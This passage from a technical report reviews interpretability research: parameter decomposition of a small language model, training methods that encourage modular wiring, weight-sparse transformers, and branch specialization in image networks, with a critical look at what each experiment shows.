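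Parameter decomposition is a proposal to divide a network's weights instead of its neurons. It writes all the weights of a trained network as a sum of parameter components. Each component has a value for every weight, though many of these values may be zero. The network should need only a few components to process each input. Csordás and colleagues' masks also worked on weights, but they kept or removed each weight as a whole. In a parameter decomposition, a weight of 2.5 may be the sum of 1 from one component and 1.5 from another.

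### A two-by-two example

Suppose a layer doubles its first input and triples its second. Its weight matrix is diag(2, 3), which has 2 and 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and we can write it as the sum of two pieces:

diag(2, 3) = diag(2, 0) + diag(0, 3).

For the input (5, 0), the first piece gives (10, 0) and the second gives (0, 0), so we could remove the second piece without changing the output. The input (5, 1) needs both pieces.

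Sorting the neurons into two groups would work equally well here, but not for the matrix with rows (2.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 2.5). This matrix is the sum of an all-ones matrix and one with rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5). The input (5, 5) gives (10, 10) from the first piece and zero from the second, while (5, −5) gives zero from the first and (15, −15) from the second. Each of these inputs needs only one piece, but both pieces involve every neuron and every weight.

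All four pieces in these examples have rank one, so each computes one number from the input and writes it out along one direction. The all-ones piece, for instance, adds the two inputs and sends the total to both outputs.

### What makes a good decomposition

There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum, and most of them are useless. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements:

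- The components add up to the network's weights.
- Each input needs as few components as possible.
- For each input, removing any combination of the other components, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

Without the last requirement, we could call the whole network one component. The third requirement rules out decompositions that contain more mechanisms than the network does. Suppose a network consists of a single weight of 2, which it uses for both red and blue objects. We could split this weight into a "red" component of 2, a "blue" component of 2 and a leftover component of −2. They add up to 2, each is simple, and each object seems to need only one of them. But for a red object, removing only the leftover component changes the weight to 4, and removing only the blue component changes it to 0.

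### From attributions to an adversary

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. For each input, it used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output, kept the *k* highest-scoring components, and trained them to reproduce the network's output together. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one in which each mechanism spanned several layers. But every component took as much memory as the whole network, gradient-based estimates of importance can be wrong, and researchers had to choose *k*. Apollo Research, where the team worked, acknowledged that the method needed a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together, probably because *k* was fixed.

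In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large components with rank-one subcomponents, each confined to one weight matrix. They also replaced the attribution scores with a learned prediction. For each input, a helper network gives every subcomponent a causal importance *g* between 0 (removable) and 1 (necessary). Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

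*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*,

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with *g* = 1 always stays intact, while one with *g* = 0 may keep any fraction of its strength. If the output changes, either the subcomponents or the predictions of their importance have to improve. A penalty on large values of *g* prevents the helper network from calling everything necessary.

This version worked on harder toy networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted it to transformers by letting the importance of a subcomponent depend on the surrounding words. The paper decomposed GPT-2-small's behaviour on only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing one or two rank-one directions in the first MLP block made the model much less likely to predict the correct sport for one athlete and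 hardly affected its prediction for the other. However, two sentences leave nearly all of the model unexplained, and because they leave so many weights unused, the decomposition may include computations that the model doesn't perform.

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied the third version, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a whole language model. Half of the method's reconstruction training still uses random values of *r*. For the other half, an optimizer searches for the values that damage the output most.

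A small calculation shows why this test is stricter. Imagine 100 supposedly unnecessary subcomponents that each change a word's score by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. If each keeps a random fraction of its strength, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical error is about 0.3. An adversary can keep the 50 that raise the score and remove the 50 that lower it, which produces an error of 5. Random sampling would almost never try that combination. When the researchers trained without an adversary, an adversary could later make the model's predictions worse than random guesses.

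The same calculation shows that the test can be too strict. If the 100 small effects are noise from mechanisms the network isn't using, we might still want to call those mechanisms unnecessary. The researchers therefore evaluate a decomposition with an adversary that must use the same values of *r* for a whole batch of texts, so it can't exploit the noise in a single text. They don't know exactly how much robustness a good decomposition should have.

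They also added a penalty on how often the model needs each subcomponent. A subcomponent needed half the time adds slightly more to the penalty than two subcomponents each needed a quarter of the time. This favors separating two unrelated jobs that happen to fit into one rank-one subcomponent.

### How well do the pieces reproduce a language model?

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, of which Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 28 million. They left out the weights that convert words to and from the model's internal representation. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but the method used only about 10,000. On average, the model needs 205 of these at each token.

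The table shows the model's loss with different subcomponents in place. The last column gives the share of its total training computation that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Necessary ones, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Necessary ones only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

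The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 cancels an improvement that took most of the training. The 205 subcomponents per token therefore capture much of what the model learned early but miss many later refinements.

The adversarial results are weaker. After 20 steps of searching, an adversary that can change only the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents shifts the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83, which is above the 0.7 that Shilov and colleagues used as their threshold for a changed prediction. After 160 steps the divergence is 25, so the third requirement holds only against a fairly weak adversary.

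The main alternatives are transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP block. They use many more units than the block has, but only a few are active at a time. A per-layer transcoder imitates one block, while the units of a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to later layers. A transcoder's units are often easier to interpret than neurons. But researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread point out that a transcoder can produce nearly the right output by a different mechanism from the original network's, so it may behave differently from that network on unfamiliar inputs.

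When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks at once, their subcomponents raised the loss less than standard transcoders with similar numbers of active parts did. This comparison favours their method, because they trained the subcomponents to reproduce the model's final output but trained the transcoders to reproduce each block's output. When they trained the transcoders on the final output too, the advantage disappeared. One set of per-layer transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the subcomponents.

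However, those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained for. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when each one received input that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The subcomponents raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in all the set-ups. This is a good reason to prefer subcomponents for learning how the model itself works, because a faithful part should keep working when its surroundings change slightly.

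To compare interpretability, the researchers gave a language model several texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The subcomponents scored about as well as standard transcoders, but only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. The subcomponents scored better than transcoders trained on the final output.

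Transcoders also tend to split one general feature into many narrow ones when they have more units available, but parameter decomposition doesn't seem to. With half to four times the original number of subcomponents available, it used between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted somewhat differently from the 10,000 figure), while the transcoders used nearly all their units.

### Computations that cross attention heads

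An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies more information from the tokens that match best. Wang's partition of GPT-2 assigned each head to just one community. Parameter decomposition can instead find a computation that uses parts of several heads.

In the second layer of Bushnaq and colleagues' model, many attention heads attend to the previous few tokens, and one does so especially strongly. This behaviour depends largely on one subcomponent of the query weights and one of the key weights, each spread over several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference to the average attention.

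The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and brackets. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Another query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It directs attention to earlier instances of "it" or "there", which helps the model recognise phrases such as "there is". This detector is crude and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

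These are better examples of functional parts than whole heads. The evidence is strongest for attention to recent tokens, which the researchers tested by ablation. For the other two behaviours, they mainly examined how the weights and activations interact.

### Tracing two predictions

After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the subcomponents necessary for this prediction and drew a graph of how strongly the resulting 150 influence one another. In one of the two main pathways, attention in the last layer carries information about the princess's gender from "princess" to "lost". In the other, MLP subcomponents detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

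They then repeated the search without the adversary or random ablations and found a graph of six subcomponents, which almost exactly matched the strongest parts of the two pathways. With only these six in place, the probability of "her" was 0.895, higher than in the full model. These six don't fully explain the prediction, though, because the probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary chose how much of the other subcomponents to keep. The six can produce "her", but they can't suppress the parts of the model that raise the probability of other words. Even the larger graph is incomplete, since an adversary lowers its probability of "her" to 0.443.

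For "The prince lost", the search found 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the first graph. The six strongest again produced the right pronoun, "his". When the researchers ran the princess sentence with those six, the model also predicted "his", which suggests that it uses male pronouns by default.

The other case was "< u , v", after which the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. Of the 158 subcomponents in this graph, two in the MLP blocks contribute most directly. Removing both from the full model lowered the probability to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing symbols, so it still had information that something was open, but not which kind of bracket. Information about the opening bracket reaches the current token partly through two attention layers in sequence, because the second layer's output helps the third layer locate an opening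 bracket.

This case also shows how a sufficiency test can mislead. Removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents at the last token reduced the probability of ">" in the full model to 0.015. The same removal left the probability at almost 1 in the graph when everything outside it was switched off. Someone testing only the isolated graph would have concluded that this layer didn't matter.

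Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the same problem probably affects much of the earlier work that uses masking to find small subnetworks. That would include Csordás and colleagues' masks. It also calls for caution with Shilov and colleagues' sufficiency test, which removes all the other neurons in the chosen layers at once. Such tests can still show that a small part of the network can produce a behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that the rest of the network plays no part in it.

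### Editing the model by hand

If we know what a subcomponent does, we should be able to predict the effect of changing it. The researchers chose one in the third layer that activates at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and changed its output direction to favour the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

They compared this edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small matrices and adds them to the existing weights. With only ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it did better on both. The researchers say they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it, so we shouldn't expect most edits to be this easy.

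*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* reports a stronger result from a later experiment on the same model. A researcher at Goodfire destroyed the model's ability to predict German by changing the strength of one subcomponent. Finding the right strength took about four German tokens, while LoRA needed 32 for a similar result. But the decomposition had already used plenty of German text, so the comparison understates how much data the method needs.

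Although the training objective protected only English, French and Spanish remained almost unharmed, whereas LoRA often damaged both. An earlier attempt with 16 subcomponents had also damaged other languages, because most of those subcomponents were labeled as representing foreign text in general rather than German. The labels weren't fully reliable, however. The single subcomponent's label mentioned only German, but changing that subcomponent also damaged Italian, and a closer look showed that it wasn't specific to German.

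### Combining pieces into larger components

A subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix, so a mechanism that spans several layers needs several of them. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents by how often the model needs them at the same token. Their algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges groups to reduce

Σ *s*ᵢ (log₂ *k* + α*r*ᵢ),

where *k* is the number of groups, *s*ᵢ is the number of tokens that need group *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. The first term is the cost of naming a group each time the model needs it, and the second is the cost of describing its contents. The setting α determines how much the second cost matters.

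Merging two subcomponents that the model always uses together saves one name per token and adds nothing to the description. If the model never uses them together, merging them means that every use of one requires a description of both. With 10,000 groups and α = 6.6, the algorithm merges two equally common subcomponents if each appears in slightly more than half of the other's uses.

The researchers rarely used these groups, because most subcomponents were interpretable without them. In the bracket example, one group combined a subcomponent from the second layer with two from the third, all responding mainly to opening angle brackets. But the researchers didn't tune α carefully, and the algorithm can't group subcomponents that work together at different tokens, as queries and keys often do.

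As a result, the language model experiments have mostly produced small pieces of single matrices. They provide little evidence yet for the larger components that motivated the approach, such as one that stores a fact across many layers. Much of the work of understanding a model also remains after it has been split into 10,000 pieces, even if each piece has a clear label.

### Scale, and whether there are true mechanisms to find

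*Interpreting language model parameters*, the post announcing the results, describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but the computation it requires is a reason for caution. The helper network that predicts causal importance has, by its published dimensions, about 540 million parameters, roughly 19 times as many as the weights it helps to decompose. Training the decomposition took about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter as many as training the model itself, and each step included several rounds of adversarial search. A larger model may not need a proportionally larger helper, but results from a single model of this size can't settle this.

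The method also depends on different inputs needing different parts. In a reply to a comment on the announcement, one of the researchers acknowledged that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every token.

One reader of the post *Stochastic parameter decomposition* objected that when a matrix simply passes superposed features on, the method can't separate them and has to keep the whole matrix. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, a matrix that copies the two neurons' outputs is the sum of three rank-one pieces, one for each feature's direction. But when only the first feature is present, its own piece produces just two-thirds of the output and the other two produce the rest, so none of the three can be removed.

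This objection is strongest if each matrix's output has to stay exactly the same. The method compares the network's final outputs instead, and later nonlinear steps may correct small distortions. Still, the language model results don't clearly show that the method separates features in superposition. In the second layer, the query, key, value and output matrices use 15, 48, 226 and 97 subcomponents, far fewer than the 768 directions each matrix could handle without superposition.

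If the network has one correct set of mechanisms, repeated runs of a good method should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average similarity was 0.28, where 1 means identical, up from 0.01 before training. The directions that subcomponents read from and write to had average similarities of about 0.5 when compared separately. Standard per-layer transcoders reached 0.81 and cross-layer ones 0.61, although transcoders trained on the final output scored only 0.44 and 0.35.

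The runs therefore agree far more than expected by chance, but they don't converge on the same subcomponents. The researchers suggest that a large network may have many equally faithful decompositions. A subcomponent could then still help predict or edit the model's behaviour, as the German example shows, but finding it in one decomposition wouldn't establish that it is one of the network's basic parts.

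## Can training make a network more modular, and is the result easier to interpret?

Ordinary training optimizes a network's outputs, and a non-modular network can produce the same outputs as a modular one. Researchers can encourage modularity while keeping a standard architecture, for example by penalizing every connection. This reliably changes how the network is connected, but it is less clear that it makes the network easier to understand, and one research group withdrew a paper in which it had claimed that it does.

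### Costly connections

Connections between biological neurons use space and energy, and neuroscientists have suggested that brains are modular partly because short wiring saves both. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested this idea by simulating evolution. Their small networks received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to determine whether both sides contained a pattern from a given set. A network can do this by checking each side separately and then combining the two answers.

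In each generation, the more successful networks produced more copies, with random mutations. In one set of 50 runs, selection depended only on accuracy. In another, it also favoured networks with shorter connections, although this criterion applied only a quarter of the time.

| After 25,000 generations | Accuracy only | Accuracy and wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
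| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one neuron that solves each side perfectly | 0% | 39% |

The researchers then searched for the best network at each combination of modularity and wiring cost. They found perfectly accurate networks at many levels of modularity, but those with the lowest wiring cost were modular. Selecting for accuracy alone therefore did little to favor modules, while adding a wiring cost did favor them.

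Some of the modules also did useful work separately. When the task changed from detecting whether both sides contained a pattern to detecting whether either side did, networks that had evolved with a wiring cost typically adapted in 3 generations, while the others took 65. A network with separate left and right modules only has to change how it combines their outputs.

However, the wiring penalty also increased modularity on a task that required combining information from all eight pixels, though *Q* stayed lower than on the two-sided task. The penalty can therefore produce groups even when the task has no natural parts.

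### Training for a low n-cut

Filan and colleagues tried two methods of increasing clusterability directly. The first adds a term to the training loss that penalizes the *k* smallest eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian. No partition into *k* groups can have an n-cut below the sum of these eigenvalues, so reducing them makes a low n-cut possible. The eigenvalues generally change smoothly with the weights, and penalizing them doesn't require deciding in advance which neurons belong together. The n-cut would be an awkward penalty because it depends on a partition and jumps whenever a neuron changes groups.

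In the earlier example with two inputs and two hidden neurons, the strong weights were *s* = 0.9 and the weak ones *w* = 0.1, so the second-smallest eigenvalue is 2*w*/(*s* + *w*) = 0.2. Lowering both weak weights by 0.01 reduces it by about 0.018, while raising both strong weights by 0.01 reduces it by only 0.002. The penalty would therefore mostly weaken the links between groups here, rather than strengthen the links inside them.

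The second method changes only the network's initial weights. It gives each neuron a random tag, then makes the weights between neurons with the same tag larger than the others. Suppose there are twelve equally common tags. Without the adjustment, the n-cut would be about 11, as for any twelve random groups. If the weights between neurons with the same tag were 11 times as large as the rest, they would make up half of the total weight, and the n-cut would be about 6.

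In MLPs, both methods made networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. But random tags contain no information about the task, so if a network keeps the groups it started with, this shows that it can work within an arbitrary division of its neurons. The groups may take on different jobs during training, but the n-cut doesn't measure this.

### Giving neurons a position

Liu and colleagues brought the biological idea to ordinary gradient-based training. In a standard MLP, the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so no connection is longer than any other. Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) places every neuron at a point in space and charges each weight for its length. Training minimises

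prediction error + λ Σ (length × |weight|),

plus a small charge for the constants that neurons add to their inputs. If horizontal positions run from 0 to 1, the length of a connection between neighbouring layers is

*A* × horizontal distance + *y*,

where *y* is the spacing between layers. For some tasks, Liu and colleagues used *A* = 2 and *y* = 0.1. A connection that goes straight up then has a length of 0.1, while one that crosses the whole width has a length of 2.1 and costs 21 times as much for the same weight. With *A* = 0, every connection has the same length and the penalty becomes ordinary L1 regularization.

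Gradient descent can fail to shorten long connections. Suppose a useful neuron on the far left has strong connections to neurons on the far right. To shorten them gradually, training would have to weaken this neuron while building a replacement on the right, which could temporarily increase the error. BIMT can instead swap the neuron's position with that of another neuron in the same layer. Both neurons keep their weights, so the network computes the same function with shorter wiring. Every 200 steps, the algorithm considers the neurons with the most total connection weight and makes the swaps that shorten the wiring most.

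Liu and colleagues tested the method on small problems whose structure they knew. In one, the network had to compute two formulas with no inputs in common, *x*₂² + sin(π*x*₄) and (*x*₁ + *x*₃)³, and it split into two separate parts. In another, the three outputs were *x*₁², *x*₁² + *x*₂² and *x*₁² + *x*₂² + *x*₃², and one layer ended up with three active neurons, one for each square. When the network had to compute the distance √((*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*x*₃ − *x*₄)²), the only active neuron in one layer closely tracked the quantity under the square root.

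| Task | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate formulas (loss) | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Sums of shared squares (loss) | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance formula (loss) | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Addition modulo 59 (accuracy) | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST digits (accuracy) | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Liu and colleagues call the drop in performance modest. The loss values are all small, but the one for the distance formula rose about elevenfold, and the MNIST network made a third more mistakes.

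The network for addition modulo 59 formed three parallel modules. Removing one reduced accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. These drops suggest that each module narrows down the possibilities and that the network needs all three to settle on one answer. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but if each of three voters knew the answer, any two would be enough. The modules have separate wiring but perform one task together, as in the split-wiring example at the start of this report.

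Another network learned to combine reorderings of four objects. It used nine active input neurons, which matches the nine numbers in a known representation of each reordering as a 3 × 3 table. One neuron indicated whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. But a linear transformation from the table to the neurons' activations left more than half of the squared activation unexplained, so the matching count doesn't mean that the network uses this representation.

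The final wiring is also sensitive to small changes in the starting weights. In a network trained on modular addition, adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to those weights noticeably changed the connections near the output, although the overall shape stayed similar. Descriptions of particular modules may therefore not apply to a network retrained in almost the same way.

These networks are small enough that a person can see the modules in a drawing of the connections. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work on larger problems. A drawing of a language model would have far too many lines to read, even if training removed most of the connections.

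### Modules in agents that move around a grid

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, by Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, extended BIMT to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The agents moved around small grids. In two of the tasks, one flat and one three-dimensional, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. In the third, it had to go to the correct one of two keys. The networks took the positions of objects relative to the agent as input and output a direction to move.

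The researchers replaced the L1 penalty with a logarithmic one, which encourages networks to have fewer connections. The L1 penalty is the same for two weights of 1 as for one weight of 2. With a penalty of ln(1 + |weight|), the two smaller weights add 1.39 in total, while the larger one adds 1.10. The researchers multiplied weights by an adjusted distance before taking the logarithm, and swapped neurons as Liu and colleagues did. After training, they pruned the smallest weights and continued training without the penalty.

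The networks developed a module for each axis of movement. For instance, one module connected the inputs for an object's left–right position to the outputs for moving left and right. In the key task, both modules still used the input that identified the correct key, which makes sense because the agent needs it to move along either axis.

When modules first appeared, the agents' success rate had fallen by 11.4% in the flat obstacle task, 12.5% in the three-dimensional one and 0.8% in the key task. Training took 17% longer on average, but the final networks had roughly 90% to 96% fewer parameters.

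The researchers found the modules automatically with the extended Louvain method described earlier, which considers both weights and activity. They then tested each module in two ways, running the agent for 10,000 episodes. One test disabled the module by setting all its parameters to −50. The other reversed the sign of every parameter so that the module would output wrong instructions.

Disabling one module in a three-dimensional network reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In a key network, disabling the vertical module reduced up and down moves by 95%. The modules were less distinct in a key network trained with a weaker penalty, and disabling them reduced vertical moves by 91% but horizontal moves by only 42%. In the obstacle tasks, disabling a module didn't increase the proportion of actions that ended in failure, so the remaining modules apparently still worked.

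These results are less surprising than they look because the modules include the outputs for particular moves, and large negative weights there could suppress those moves whatever the rest of the module computes. Reversing the signs is more informative. In the key network, vertical moves originally led to 37 successes for every failure. After the reversal, they led to 103 failures for every success, so the module had been helping to choose the right direction as well as enabling the moves.

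The tasks also make modules easy to find, because the designers already separated the inputs and outputs by direction. Dividing a network would be harder if it received a raw image or if its decisions didn't separate as neatly.

The clearest practical benefit came from the video game Pong. The network's sparse wiring showed that it relied heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle. This worked because the opponent always followed the ball, but it would fail against an opponent with a different strategy. The researchers removed that input and retrained the agent, which then performed only slightly worse. Others had already noticed this flaw in Pong agents, but the example shows how a readable network can help someone correct a mistake. Because the network formed just one module, the benefit came from having few connections rather than from modularity.

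### A loss that separates clusters

Golechha and colleagues use a simpler penalty that can be applied to larger networks. They divide the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix into *k* matching clusters and calculate

*C* = Σ *W*ᵢⱼ² inside clusters / Σ *W*ᵢⱼ² in the whole matrix.

*C* is the share of squared weight that stays inside the clusters. It is about 1/*k* for a random division into *k* clusters and 1 if no connections run between clusters. Training minimises the prediction error minus λ*C*, which favours moving weight into the clusters. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant doesn't change *C*, so shrinking all the weights together doesn't raise it.

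The researchers trained small classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, and several language models. In the image classifiers, they used four clusters and λ = 20. The penalty had a dramatic effect on Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters:

| Number of clusters | Random division | Before fine-tuning | After two passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
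| 2 | 50.0% | 60.1% | 98.3% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 24.0% | 96.6% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 12.0% | 94.6% |

These high scores overstate how independent the clusters are, because squaring the weights makes small connections look less important than they are. With four clusters, 3.4% of the squared weight lies outside them, but if the inputs are equally active and vary independently, the combined signal from the other clusters is about a fifth as strong as the signal from a neuron's own cluster. Béna and Goodman's networks also stayed weakly specialised until the connections between their modules had almost disappeared.

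Golechha and colleagues tested whether the clusters did separate jobs by switching off all but one cluster, and by switching off one cluster at a time. They ran the same tests on models without modular training, using arbitrary groups of neurons in place of clusters.

In GPT-2, the individual modules in one layer were less capable than the arbitrary groups. For about 80% of the examples, no single module was enough to produce the right answer. If each module did a complete job by itself, we would expect one module to be enough much more often. In most other settings, modular and ordinary models performed similarly.

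The researchers also trained a Gemma model with about a billion parameters on chemistry questions, which they had sorted by topic. Its clusters didn't specialise in different topics, and the modular model answered less accurately than the ordinary one. They conclude that modularity doesn't reduce overall performance in the models and tasks they tried, but the Gemma result is an exception.

One result on Wikipedia examples isn't good evidence for or against specialisation, because the paper interprets it inconsistently. The number of clusters that could predict the answer alone differed between modular and ordinary versions of GPT-2. According to the main text, only one or two clusters could solve most examples in the modular model, but according to an appendix, the same measurements show that three could.

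The modular transformer appears to have learned the same algorithm for addition modulo 113 as an ordinary transformer. Both represent numbers as repeating waves. Golechha and colleagues argue that separate clusters would make the modular transformer's circuits easier to find. That could save researchers time, but it would not make the algorithm simpler.

### Smaller circuits, but not separate jobs

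The researchers' interpretation changed as they did more experiments. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) reported that clusters learned disjoint and smaller circuits for the CIFAR-10 classes. The abstract of the expanded paper made a similar claim in February 2025, but the July 2025 version concluded that the clusters were no more specialised by task than those in ordinary models, although the circuits were smaller. The researchers withdrew the 2024 preprint the same month, explaining that some of its interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques hadn't scaled well.

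The result that held up is that the modular network needed fewer parameters to recognise each class. For each CIFAR-10 class, Golechha and colleagues removed the connections that didn't contribute and counted the parameters in the circuit that remained. The ordinary network's circuits had 61.25% more parameters on average, so the modular network's were about 38% smaller. The penalty acts directly on only about 1% of the network's weights, so deleting those weights can't account for the difference.

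Modular training might shrink a class's circuit simply by making a few first-layer neurons unnecessary. About 97% of the network's parameters connect the image features to the first layer of 64 hidden neurons. Each of these neurons has 4,096 incoming weights, so removing even a few cuts thousands of parameters from the circuit. The circuit would be much smaller, but the remaining computation might be just as difficult to explain.

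Golechha and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that modularity makes a network simpler. A ReLU network applies a different linear function for each pattern of active and inactive neurons, and they argue that dividing a layer into modules greatly reduces the number of patterns. As with the joint states counted earlier, this reduction applies only if a researcher can study completely separate modules one at a time. The network's overall behaviour doesn't become as simple as that of its individual modules.

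The researchers suggest that their penalty may operate at the wrong level of detail. A model's sub-tasks may not correspond to chemistry topics or image classes, so the researchers propose detecting the sub-tasks automatically. This could reveal some that their tests missed. But a penalty that only measures connections still does not directly favor giving each cluster a different sub-task.

### What sparse weights can do alone

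A network can have simple circuits without all its neurons being divided into modules. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then found the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. On average, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuits could still perform the tasks when the researchers replaced everything else with its average activation, and removing the circuits severely damaged performance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found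 that many individual nonzero weights also had understandable roles, far more than in dense models. However, weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run. Greater sparsity also makes a model of a given size less capable, and researchers have struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Did these experiments measure interpretability?

Filan and colleagues used n-cut to measure clustering and reported how much accuracy the networks lost with it, but neither result measures how well a person can understand the groups. Golechha and colleagues went further by testing specialisation and circuit size, but circuit size is also an indirect measure of interpretability. A small circuit could be harder to understand than a larger one if it contains several neurons that nobody can explain and the larger one repeats a simple pattern.

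Similarly, Gao, Meng and colleagues write that researchers mostly evaluate intrinsic methods by sparsity, modularity or similar properties, which don't reliably reflect what people can interpret. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of formal measures makes it difficult to compare interpretability methods. Their interventions tested what the modules control, but not whether dividing the network made it easier for people to understand.

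Liu and colleagues relied mainly on looking at the networks and checking whether the neurons matched known formulas. This is reasonable evidence that the method can reveal structure researchers already expect, but a weaker test of whether they could discover something unfamiliar. It would be more useful to give researchers a modular and an ordinary network with the same accuracy and measure how quickly and correctly they explain each. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes a version of this comparison for automated tools. The paper considers whether modular training might speed up the search for circuits, or distort the network and make good circuits harder to find.

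The experiments with sparse weights include the best test of understanding. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues studied how a model decides whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list. Its circuit detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text, so the signal weakens as the text gets longer. The researchers predicted from this that the model would fail to close nested lists correctly if they were long enough, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

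This prediction is stronger evidence than a small circuit alone, because the explanation revealed a failure that the researchers could check in the complete model. But they examined only three circuits by hand, picked ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The sparse wiring made careful analysis possible, but a person still had to work out what the neurons did.

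## Are branches, experts and other built-in modules interpretable?

A designer can decide in advance where a network's modules will be, instead of encouraging them to form during training. Researchers then know where the modules are and only have to work out what each one does.

Hard separation gives each module its own path through the network. Parallel branches, for instance, can't exchange information until a later layer combines their outputs. Soft separation leaves the modules connected but makes them compete for input. In some designs, a small network called a gate or router scores the modules and sends the input to those with the highest scores. In others, each module uses attention to compare the input with its own pattern, and the modules that match best process it. Training determines what the modules do in all these designs, even though the architecture fixes where they are.

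### Branches in image networks

The designers of AlexNet, an early deep network for recognising images, split it into two branches so they could train it on two graphics processors. In the first layer, one branch learned to detect black-and-white edges and textures, and the other learned to detect broad patches of colour. Voss and colleagues call this pattern branch specialization, and they found it in other networks too (*Branch Specialization*, 2021).

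Their clearest examples come from InceptionV1, where many layers have four branches of different sizes. In one early layer, all nine neurons that distinguish colour from black and white were in the smallest branch, which had only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. In the next layer, all 30 neurons that respond to curves, circles, spirals and similar shapes were in the smallest branch, which had 96 of the 480 neurons. If neurons were distributed among the branches at random, the probability of all of them being in the smallest branch would be below one in 100 million for the colour neurons and far lower for the shape neurons.

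A label such as "the curve branch" is still incomplete, because curve detectors make up less than a third of that branch. The branch also contains many detectors for boundaries, eyes and fur, some of which share simpler components with the curve detectors.

AlexNet's division into colour and black-and-white reappears when researchers retrain the network, split the early layers of other architectures in two, or train on a different set of photographs. Voss and colleagues suggest that training reinforces small initial differences. If the first layer of a branch happens to detect some colours, the easiest features for the next layer to build are more colour detectors, which then make it more useful for the first layer to detect colour.

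The division may also exist without branches. When researchers analysed the weights between the first two layers of an unbranched part of InceptionV1, the main difference in how neurons connected was between colour and black-and-white. The second largest difference seemed to be between fine and coarse patterns. This suggested that a layer with four branches would divide in both ways, and a small four-branch network they built roughly did.

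The specialised branches in InceptionV1 also use larger filters than their neighbours, which might suit them to particular features. Voss and colleagues argue that filter size can't fully explain the specialisation, because the two early layers have similar features but their large-filter branches specialise differently. Bozoukov (2025) later used sparse autoencoders to find examples of specialisation throughout a series of deeper layers. Similar features tended to appear in branches with the same filter size, so filter size probably matters.

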